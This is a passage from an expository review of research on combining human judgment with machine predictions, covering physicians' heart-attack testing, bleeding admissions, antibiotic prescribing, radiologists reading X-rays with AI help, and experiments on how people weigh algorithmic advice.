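It is harder to show that physicians tested too few high-risk patients. They tested only 38% of the patients in the top risk group. If the model's predictions were right, testing the others would have found 2,738 more blockages, about ten times the 266 that physicians found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible and show why the model was wrong. For patients who had an ECG, they built a second model that could read it. The predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, and for all of the untested patients at highest risk. Physicians had useful information that the first model lacked, so a simple comparison with that model would have greatly exaggerated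 their mistakes.

The researchers therefore counted deaths, cardiac arrests and lab-confirmed heart attacks among untested patients over the next 30 days. Under widely used clinical rules, physicians should consider a test when the chance of such an event is at least 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so physicians were right not to test most people. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk groups and 6.8% in the next. Those two groups made up only 0.9% of untested patients, but the rate was above 2% in each of the four highest groups, which together made up 6.9%. The rates in these groups should have been low if physicians had left the patients untested because they knew them to be safe.

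### Did the physicians have good reasons?

These events show that the patients were in danger, but a physician may recognize the danger and also know that the patient wouldn't survive the treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients aged 80 or over, patients with illnesses such as metastatic cancer, and untested patients whose records showed signs of heart damage. A physician could still have seen frailty that wasn't in the records.

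Their first answer to this objection uses two cheap tests. Emergency physicians order an ECG for anyone they even slightly suspect of having a heart problem. They do so even if the patient is too frail for a stent, because the result helps them choose medicines and decide how closely to monitor the patient. They use the troponin test, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, in a similar way. So a physician who didn't order an ECG probably didn't suspect a heart attack, rather than suspecting one and deciding that the patient was too frail to treat.

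In the highest-risk quarter of untested patients, 27% had no ECG and 59% had no troponin test. Adverse events within 30 days occurred in 4.3% of those without an ECG, 6.6% of those without a troponin test, and 7.5% of the whole group. The lower rate among patients without an ECG suggests that physicians' suspicions contained some information, but even that rate is well above 2%. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a 2023 slide deck by Obermeyer and Mullainathan, gives smaller shares of patients without these tests (19% and 41%) but similar rates of adverse events.

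This is strong evidence that physicians overlooked some heart attacks, but it doesn't show that they erred in every one of these cases. Some patients may have refused an ECG. The count of adverse events also includes deaths from any cause, so a patient who died of pneumonia would look like a missed heart attack.

The second answer uses differences between shifts. One triage nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the physician, while another attributes the sweat to hot weather. Two similar patients who arrive at the same hour on the same day of the week can have different chances of getting a test, depending on who is working. The private facts about patients should be about the same on every shift. So if physicians were right to leave high-risk patients untested, the extra tests on high-testing shifts should not have helped those patients.

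Arriving on a high-testing shift made no difference to the health of patients overall, but it significantly reduced heart problems and deaths over the next year among high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that if the riskiest fifth of patients had all arrived on the shifts that tested most, their death rate over the year would have been 2.5 percentage points lower than the actual 7.7%.

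This conclusion requires that shifts affect patients' health only through testing. But a nurse who notices a patient sweating may also get him his medicine sooner. The researchers reply that better care in general would have helped other patients too, and they found no such effect. However, attentive care might mainly help the sickest patients.

The estimate also looks too large for testing alone to explain. Physicians tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the least testing and 32.3% in the quarter with the most, so the simulated change could raise testing by at most 26.5 percentage points. Preventing 2.5 deaths per 100 patients would then require saving at least nine lives per 100 additional tests. About half of the tests in this group lead to treatment, and elsewhere the study assumes that treatment reduces mortality by a quarter. These figures would be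 consistent only if roughly 70% of patients with an untreated blockage died within a year. Either some of the benefit came from other care, or the estimate is too high.

The comparison between shifts also covers only patients whom some teams would have tested and others wouldn't. It leaves out patients whom no team would have tested, and these may be the ones physicians had the best private reasons not to test.

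It is also unclear how many tests physicians should add. The estimate is 61% of current tests in the 2021 version but 16% in the 2023 slides, though in both, physicians would cut 62% of existing tests. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between January 2009 and June 2013. They estimated that 53% of tests were wasteful and that physicians should have tested additional high-risk patients, equal in number to at least 18% of those tested. But the Medicare data had no ECGs or information about shifts, so they are much weaker evidence against physicians having private reasons for their decisions.

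Some of the physicians' mistakes came from how they used observable information. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom they would test, while the best comparable model of actual risk used 224. Physicians gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack and too little to old lab results. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Physicians could plausibly have private information about the ECG and still misuse the records in this way. A risk score might help them with the records without replacing what they learn from the ECG, but the study didn't test this, since nobody gave the physicians the score.

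### Admitting patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues found stronger evidence of useful private information when they applied their swap test to decisions about admitting emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse, hemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score doesn't account for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient's medical record may not list them either if he has rarely seen a doctor, but the physician can ask him.

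About 42% of the study's 3,617 patients had an adverse outcome, meaning that they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return for admission within 30 days. The table compares the physicians' decisions with what would have happened if the decisions had been based on the score alone.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted |
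|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score, admitting at 2 or more | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score, admitting at 3 or more | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score, admitting at 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The physicians made the fewest correct decisions, but counting correct decisions gives an unnecessary night in the hospital the same weight as sending home someone who is bleeding dangerously. Compared with the physicians, the guideline's cutoff of 2 would have avoided roughly 190 unnecessary admissions and sent home about 15 more patients who had an adverse outcome. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to send home one of these patients than to admit someone unnecessarily.

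The physicians nevertheless did very well on the swap test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs. It would have added an error in 42 of them, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. There were only 44 such pairs partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone, which gave them few chances to use what they knew.

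Some of this success may come from how the study defined an adverse outcome. Urgent procedures counted, and an admitted patient can easily have one, while a patient sent home counted only if he died or came back. Even if physicians admitted patients at random, admission would seem to predict the outcome if some of those patients then had unnecessary procedures. A separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

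Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied the same patients again to see where the physicians' judgment was useful. For most scores, including those just above and below the cutoff of 2, physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same score.

The researchers also tested whether physicians could improve on a better algorithm than the score. The patients had 669 combinations of inputs, too many to study one by one, and most were shared by just a few people. The researchers therefore grouped patients whom no simple decision tree could usefully tell apart, which left seven groups. The physicians' judgment still added information that no such tree could supply. A hospital could use this method to combine the algorithm with the physician's judgment in the groups where that judgment has proved informative,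 and rely on the algorithm alone in the others.

The bleeding and heart-attack studies conflict less than they seem to. The bleeding model used nine inputs and the heart-attack model used 16,405, so physicians had much more information that the bleeding model lacked. Some of what they knew about bleeding patients, such as a prescription for a blood thinner, may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files. The bleeding study is therefore a good reason to keep physicians involved when a hospital uses the nine-input score, but weaker evidence that they could improve on a model that used the whole medical record.

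### Antibiotics and the middle of the risk range

A physician's knowledge may be more useful for some patients than for others. In their 2023 working paper *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, Ribers and Ullrich studied this with data on suspected urinary tract infections in Denmark. General practitioners there often have to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic immediately or wait about three days for a lab result. An infected patient who waits stays sick longer, but every prescription contributes to antibiotic resistance.

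The lab result arrives whether or not the physician prescribes, so the researchers know whether each patient had an infection. This avoids the selective labels problem for the prescribing decision, but the data include only patients whose physician sent a sample to the lab.

The study covers 65,919 first consultations between 2010 and 2012. About 38% of the patients had a bacterial infection. Physicians immediately prescribed antibiotics to 61% of the infected patients and 26% of the others. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict infections from administrative records, including earlier prescriptions, test results, age, education and the same kinds of facts about other household members.

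At the same predicted risk, patients who got a prescription were more likely to have an infection than those who didn't, so the physicians had useful information that wasn't in the records. They had heard the patient describe the pain and often had the result of a quick urine test. The difference in infection rates was largest for patients in the middle of the risk range, where the algorithm was least certain.

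At the extremes of predicted risk, physicians made many decisions that the records could have corrected. Among patients who got antibiotics, only 27 of the 100 with the lowest predicted risk had an infection. Among those who had to wait, 81 of the 100 with the highest predicted risk had one.

Ribers and Ullrich therefore simulated a rule that divides the decisions:

- If the predicted chance of infection is 32% or less, the patient waits for the lab result.
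- If it is about 60% or more, he gets an antibiotic immediately.
- In between, the physician decides.

The rule would leave 53% of decisions to physicians and reverse 15% of all the decisions they had made. Applied to 48,406 consultations in 2011 and 2012, it would have reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 8.1% and prescriptions to uninfected patients by 20.3%, without changing the number of infected patients treated immediately. The researchers found that only rules combining the algorithm with physicians' decisions improved on what the physicians had done, so by this measure the combination achieves complementarity.

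This simulation assumes that physicians would follow the rule. The gain may differ for patients whose physicians didn't send a sample to the lab, perhaps because they already felt sure of the diagnosis. The rule also delays treatment for some infected patients who would otherwise have been treated at once, in exchange for treating others sooner.

Physicians' advantage over the algorithm was largest where they did the most quick urine tests in the clinic. So part of their private information is a test result that a clinic could record and give to the algorithm. Ribers and Ullrich found no sign that physicians relied on a simpler model than the one that best predicted the outcome, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer did.

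An alternative is to show physicians the prediction and let them make every decision. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, simulated this for the same kind of patient. Prescriptions fell by 25.4%, much more than under the rule, but physicians also treated 13.2% fewer infections immediately.

This happens because of how physicians weigh the two harms. The researchers estimate that the average physician weighs the social harm of one prescription at 0.56 of the benefit of promptly curing one patient. Such a physician should prescribe only when the chance of infection is above 56%, and the algorithm would show her that many of her patients are below that. Whether patients are better off than under a fixed rule depends on how serious a problem antibiotic resistance is. The simulation also assumes that physicians correctly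 combine the prediction with what they learn in the clinic, so its results would be too optimistic if physicians counted the same facts twice.

### Departures from a guideline on blood thinners

Research on strokes shows how much an assessment of physicians' decisions can depend on which harms the researcher counts. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have about five times the usual risk of a stroke. The blood thinner warfarin lowers that risk but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Under a 2006 guideline, who should take warfarin depends on a score called CHADS2. Patients get two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75. Physicians often depart from the guideline.

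In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) asked whether physicians had good reasons for departing from treatment guidelines. They used eight randomized trials to estimate which patients benefit most from treatment. They concluded that measurable differences in benefit did not justify most departures, and that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

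The same researchers have since reached a much less confident conclusion. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, slides from February 2025) examines about 112,000 patients in the US veterans' health system who were newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation between 2002 and 2013. The patients for whom warfarin would prevent the most strokes also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding, which CHADS2 doesn't take into account. The trials are of limited help because they enrolled patients with a lower risk of bleeding. About 2.7% of untreated people in the trials had a serious bleed, compared with a predicted 5.0% of the veterans.

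Nobody knows how much additional bleeding warfarin causes in riskier patients, so the researchers considered two possibilities. If the added bleeding is unrelated to how much a patient benefits, strictly following the CHADS2 score does better than every physician. If it is proportional to the patient's existing bleeding risk, more than 90% of physicians do better than CHADS2, and following the score can be worse than choosing patients at random.

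The physicians seem to have weighed the risk of bleeding against the benefit, but they may not have needed private information for this, since the researchers estimated both from trials and medical records. The score leaves out bleeding, one of the two harms a physician has to consider. If she withholds warfarin from an 80-year-old who has bled before, and he then has a stroke, her decision will look like a mistake in a study that counts only strokes. But she may have predicted his risk of a stroke correctly and been more worried that the drug would kill him.

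## Diagnosis when the physician sees context the AI lacks

Researchers who study past medical decisions have to infer what physicians knew from what they did. In an experiment, researchers can control what physicians know by showing them the histories of some patients but not others.

Chest X-rays suit such an experiment because doctors often can't make a diagnosis from the image alone. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the doctor who ordered the X-ray noted a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. An AI that sees only the X-ray has to make the same prediction for two patients whose images look the same, even if only one has a cough.

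### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They ran the experiment before first releasing the study in July 2023, but the figures here are from the August 2026 revision.

Every radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with an AI's predictions, and with both. The history included the ordering doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an AI trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert used only the image, so the history was private information by design.

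Radiologists differ a great deal in skill, so the researchers mostly compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions. One group of 159 read 60 cases each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same case twice. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's predictions. The last 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

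Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the radiologists against the judgment of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. A disease counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

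On average, the radiologists' probabilities were 0.22 away from the panel's answer, which was either 0 or 1. Having the history reduced this distance by 4%, or a little less than 0.01. Having the AI's predictions made no significant difference. There was also no clear sign that radiologists used the AI better when they knew the history.

The history therefore helps, but only a little, and some of the measured benefit may come from how the radiologists were scored. They were scored against a panel that had read the same notes, so reading the notes made a radiologist more likely to agree with the panel, whether or not the panel was right. Agarwal and colleagues report broadly similar results from scoring the radiologists against one another instead.

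Experiments that predate the current generation of AI also had mixed results, according to *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review. In a 1988 study, readers found subtle limb fractures significantly more accurately when the patient's history pointed to a location. In a 1990 study of chest X-rays, the history made no significant difference and added about 6.5 seconds per reading. Context may help radiologists most when it indicates where to look.

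### Why the AI's predictions did not help on average

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a random patient with a disease gets a higher risk estimate than a random patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with the estimate of a radiologist who knew the patient's history reached 0.88. This gain reflects both the radiologist's private information and her second reading of the same image.

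The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on using the panel as the standard. When the standard was instead the average reading of the other participants who had the history, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists. The combination still did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to it. To work out how they combined the two, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They estimated

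log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A perfect Bayesian would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI added to her own knowledge. In the model that fit best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading. Two other models, which fit significantly worse, put b at 0.25 and 0.53.

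Radiologists therefore gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, much like the chatbot users in Bennouna's analysis. But too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse. If she adjusts her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, she changes her decision only when a perfect Bayesian would have changed it too. The harm came from radiologists counting the same X-ray twice, once in their own reading and again in the AI's prediction.

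Suppose 15% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a faint patch puts the risk at 40%. The AI analyzes the same patch and estimates 30%. Taken alone, 30% is twice the usual rate, so it looks like more evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights she would raise her estimate to 47%. But if the AI usually gives 50% for patches that worry her this much, its 30% suggests that this one is less dangerous than it looks, and she should lower her estimate instead.

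Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent evidence. The table shows how access to the AI changed the readings' distance from the panel's answer. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual change | Change for a perfect Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
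| Moves her the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. A perfect Bayesian would have reduced the average distance by about 0.08, or roughly a third, though part of that gain may come from correcting the radiologists' own estimates.

The distance measure is also flawed because it rewards overconfidence. If the true risk is 30%, an estimate of 30% is on average 0.42 away from the answer, while an estimate of zero is only 0.30 away. A radiologist who responds correctly to a warning can therefore get a worse score. But this flaw can't explain the whole result. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction also led radiologists to make more wrong decisions about follow-up, and the perfect Bayesian improved under the same measure.

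Radiologists also varied around this average, and 48% of them did better with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the radiologists and found that accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed all 227 and considered how well each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with better-matched confidence gained more from the AI. This association was weaker when radiologists had the patient's history, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the history weakened it.

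### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

Since radiologists with the AI did no better than radiologists without it, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital should divide the cases between radiologists and the AI instead. For each AI prediction, they compared the harm from mistakes made by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the AI. They assumed that each human reading cost $10 and estimated that radiologists considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed disease.

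Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed disease costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident that the disease was absent, but worse than radiologists when it was uncertain. Showing radiologists the prediction also slowed them by about 4%.

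This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make in combining evidence. If they learned to avoid them, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. A short explanation doesn't seem to be enough to teach them this, because the participants had already seen 50 examples of the AI's output and knew that it used only the X-ray. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

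Two of the same researchers later tested a division of cases in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). In July and September 2024, American adults recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, gave the probability that each statement was true but could not search the web. The participants could, and they reported using outside sources for more than 60% of statements, so they often had information that the AI lacked. The study first appeared in April 2025, and the figures here are from the August 2026 revision.

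| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI counted as confident if its probability was below about a third or above about two thirds. Dividing the cases between the AI and people achieved complementarity, though the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

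These participants also responded too little to the AI, but apparently for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the participants gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own findings. In the radiology experiment, the main weighting error was giving the AI too little weight.

The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on the 2024 participants and did not run a new experiment.

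Sending physicians only the cases where the AI is unsure can fail when private information matters most. If the AI confidently classifies an X-ray as clear, for example, no physician reads the note about the patient's cough. The rule can be right on average and still miss the rare patient whose history should overturn a confident prediction.

### When the model can read the notes

All of the history in the radiology experiment was in writing, and it was private only because the AI had no access to it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy law makes such text difficult to collect for training, since someone has to review it by hand. If the AI had been able to read the notes, vital signs and lab results as well as the X-ray, these radiologists would have had no private information. They might still have read the image better, but that would have been an advantage in processing the same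 information. The ECG in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart-attack study likewise stopped being private once a model could read it.

The same problem affects tests that give a physician and a language model the same written case. Such a test can compare their reasoning, but it can't measure the effect of private information, because the physician has none.

| Test | What the AI has | What only the physician has |
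|---|---|---|
| Written case that both read in full | The whole case | Nothing |
| Agarwal and colleagues' experiment | The X-ray | The written history |
| Live care, with an AI that reads the record | Everything recorded so far | The examination, the conversation and anything not yet recorded |
| Live care, with an AI that interviews the patient | The patient's answers | The examination and anything the patient tells only her |

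A written case also includes work a person has already done. If it says the patient is gray and sweating, somebody looked at him, noticed this and thought it worth writing down. A correct diagnosis from this description doesn't show that the model could manage without the observer. A physician who can't improve on the model's answer to a written case may also still have something to add at the bedside.

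The timing of the notes matters in live care too. Suppose a physician examines a patient, writes that she suspects pneumonia, and then runs a model that reads her note and rates pneumonia as likely. If she takes this as a second opinion, she may be counting her own suspicion twice. A model given only the records from before the examination would provide more independent evidence, but it would lack what she learned from examining the patient.

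Researchers could test what physicians still add to a model's predictions by applying Guo and colleagues' measure twice, first with a prediction the model made before the visit and then with one it made after reading the physician's notes. Any value the physician's judgment still added the second time would come from information missing from the notes or from better reasoning about what they contain.

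### Overrides and AI interviews in live care

A hospital can easily count how often physicians disagree with an AI in live care, but it is harder to tell why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The nearly 400 radiologists who read the scans agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% when it didn't.

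Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to question it. Patient mortality didn't change, but a few wrongly accepted or rejected findings might not affect it noticeably.

Some radiologists rejected half the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all. If radiologists overrode the AI mainly because of facts about individual patients, we would expect those with similar patients to differ less. The large differences suggest that skill, caution or habit also mattered, though some radiologists may have had harder cases.

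Other researchers have begun to let an AI take the patient's history. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a system based on a language model, with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at an academic medical center. Up to five days before the visit, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. Human supervisors watched every chat and never had to stop one.

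The AMIE study is good evidence that an AI can interview real patients under supervision, at least in a small group. Every patient used AMIE, so the study has no comparison group and can't show whether the interviews improved care. It also shows that the physician need not be the only one who has the patient's account of their symptoms.

A text interview still leaves some things out. The 58-year-old man with chest pain could have told an AI about his huge meal and the antacid, and another model could have read his ECG, but neither would have seen that his color was good. If his pain had changed between the chat and the appointment, only the clinician would have heard about it.

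## How people combine what they know with a prediction

A clinician who hears that a patient's pain has changed still has to decide how far to move from the model's prediction. She may split the difference between her own estimate and the model's out of habit, regardless of how much she knows. She may not know which facts the model has already used. She may also trust the model so much that she stops looking for facts of her own. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, algorithms alone, and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of the articles.

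Court and hospital records rarely show which of these things went wrong, so researchers have studied them in experiments, mostly online.

### Splitting the difference

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit they call naïve advice weighting. A person with this habit takes a weighted average of her own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weight every time. A constant weight would be reasonable if her private information were equally good in every case, but people often know something important about a few cases and nothing extra about the rest.

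Suppose a shop manager has to forecast next month's sales of a blue backpack and a red one. An algorithm forecasts 100 of each, which is the best estimate from the sales records. The manager reads the same records too optimistically and would expect 120 of each. She has no private information about the blue backpack, but a teacher has told her that 40 pupils will buy the red one for a school trip.

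| | Blue backpack | Red backpack |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 160 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 130 |
| Best forecast | 100 | 140 |

By averaging, she changes the algorithm's forecast for the blue backpack, where she has no reason to, and changes it too little for the red one, where she has a very good reason. No other constant weight would solve the problem. Giving her own forecast two thirds of the weight would get the red backpack right, but it would also raise the combined forecast for the blue one to 113. She would do better to start from the algorithm's 100 and add only the 40 sales the teacher told her about.

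In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, staying too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and straying too far when it wasn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this averaging increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. A version of the study was circulating by 2022, and *Management Science* published it in 2026.

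The researchers then tested two remedies in separate experiments. In one, telling participants which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced prediction error by 25%. In the other, they steered participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, as the manager does when she adds 40 to 100. This reduced error by 34%.

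The second remedy also protects against double counting, because a person who adjusts only for new facts doesn't adjust again for information the algorithm has already used. However, she still has to know how much each new fact matters. The teacher gave the manager a number, but a call screener who hears a caller hesitate has to guess how much to change her estimate.

In a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes, people often adjusted statistical forecasts that were reliable and left alone the ones that needed correcting (cited in Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024).

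### Reminders of what the model lacks

Call screeners in Allegheny County were often unsure which facts went into their risk score. Telling them may help less than expected, judging by Holstein and colleagues' test of a similar idea. The researchers asked 664 American adults to predict the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with a model's help. The participants had some facts about each house that the model lacked, and some of those facts were more useful than others.

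In a study that appeared in April 2023, each participant priced 12 practice houses, learning the real price after each one, then priced 12 more without feedback. During practice, the researchers made one group aware that the model lacked certain facts. A second group was also reminded, while pricing the later houses, exactly which facts the model lacked. A third group got neither.

Participants who saw the reminders were more likely to combine the model's price with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate. In all three groups, people with the model predicted more accurately than the model alone, so they were already getting some benefit from what they knew.

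Learning about the missing facts only during practice worsened the predictions of people who had spent little time browsing houses for sale. The later reminders reduced this harm. A person who learns that the model is missing a fact knows that she may need to adjust its price, but not by how much, and an inexperienced person is more likely to get the amount wrong. Combining one's own estimate with the model's more often doesn't necessarily improve predictions, since the shop manager also combined them and her forecast for the blue backpack got worse.

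It isn't clear why telling people about the model's inputs helped in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment but not in this one. Holstein and colleagues' participants saw the real prices of 12 houses before the test, so they may already have learned when to depart from the model. Holstein and colleagues also promised a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, which may have encouraged people to take risks instead of making their best estimate.

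### A photograph only the person can see

Hemmer and colleagues gave some people a single, obvious piece of private information. They trained a model to predict house listing prices from the street, city, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms and floor area. Online participants then estimated the prices of 15 houses, given the model's predicted price and a range that indicated its uncertainty. One group also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not use.

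Participants who saw the photograph achieved complementarity, measured by the average error of their estimates. They were not professional appraisers, but most people can tell a well-kept house from a neglected one and know which should cost more.

The model's average error on the 15 houses was $163,080, compared with an average price of $703,120 in the full data set, so people had plenty of room to improve on its predictions. The prices in the data were sellers' asking prices rather than final sale prices.

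Hemmer and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much a person and a model could gain from working together. In their example, a person and an AI each make the same 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. Always choosing the better of the two answers would correct eight of the AI's 13 mistakes. Correcting the other five would require answers that neither had alone. When the task is to estimate a price, averaging the two estimates can do this if one is too high and the other too low.

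In the same example, the pair actually corrects three of those eight mistakes and three of the other five, but also overrides two decisions that the AI had right. It ends up with nine errors, four fewer than the AI. A researcher who looked only at the total would miss that the two needless overrides cancelled a third of the pair's corrections.

### Less effort with a better AI

The participants in the experiments described so far had their private information in front of them. A judge or recruiter often has to look for it, and a good prediction gives her less reason to look. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either rely on an AI's assessment of an applicant or make the effort to find out whether he is good. In the simplest version, the effort always reveals the truth. She makes the effort only when the AI's assessment leaves her sufficiently unsure.

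Suppose half of all applicants are good, and checking one costs the recruiter a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to her. She will then follow the AI whenever it leaves her more than 90% sure. Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results for 100 applicants:

| AI's accuracy alone | Applicants she checks | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 49 | 1.6 |

The recruiter is better off with the stronger AI because avoiding 31 checks matters more to her than 0.6 more mistakes. Her employer, who cares only about the mistakes, is worse off. A perfect AI would eliminate mistakes, so the pair's accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

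Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. The working paper is undated but describes a 2021 investigation of Tesla's Autopilot as recent. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's math skills, and he asked the recruiters to judge only those skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without an AI. Others had an AI that was either perfect, right about 85% of the time or right about 75% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was.

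Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the résumés than those with the better one, were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically, and improved over time. Dell'Acqua reports that they judged applicants more accurately than recruiters with the better AI did, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters.

The evidence about accuracy is much weaker than the evidence about effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The last two differ by only one percentage point, and he adds that the difference was barely statistically significant on Dell'Acqua's preregistered measure, which was based on the recruiters' confidence. The instructions also described the better AI in more favorable terms, and this wording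 may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did.

Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had always followed it. Departing from its recommendations lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so their main problem was overriding the AI when it was right, rather than failing to override it when it was wrong. Reduced effort would do more harm in a job where the person can find a decisive fact, such as a defendant's reason for missing court.

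### Recommendations designed around the person

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested ways to improve how people use an algorithm's predictions. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations instead. An ordinary algorithm recommends the decision that would be best if everyone followed it. But a recommendation affects the outcome only when it changes what the person does, so McLaughlin and Spiess want the designer to consider only those cases.

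Before an algorithm recommends hiring applicants with a certain kind of record, the designer should ask which of them the manager would hire only if the algorithm recommended it. The recommendation is useful if hiring those applicants would be better, on average, than rejecting them. It doesn't matter how good the other applicants with that record are, because the manager would make the same decisions about them either way. This assumes that a recommendation to hire never leads the manager to reject someone they would otherwise have hired.

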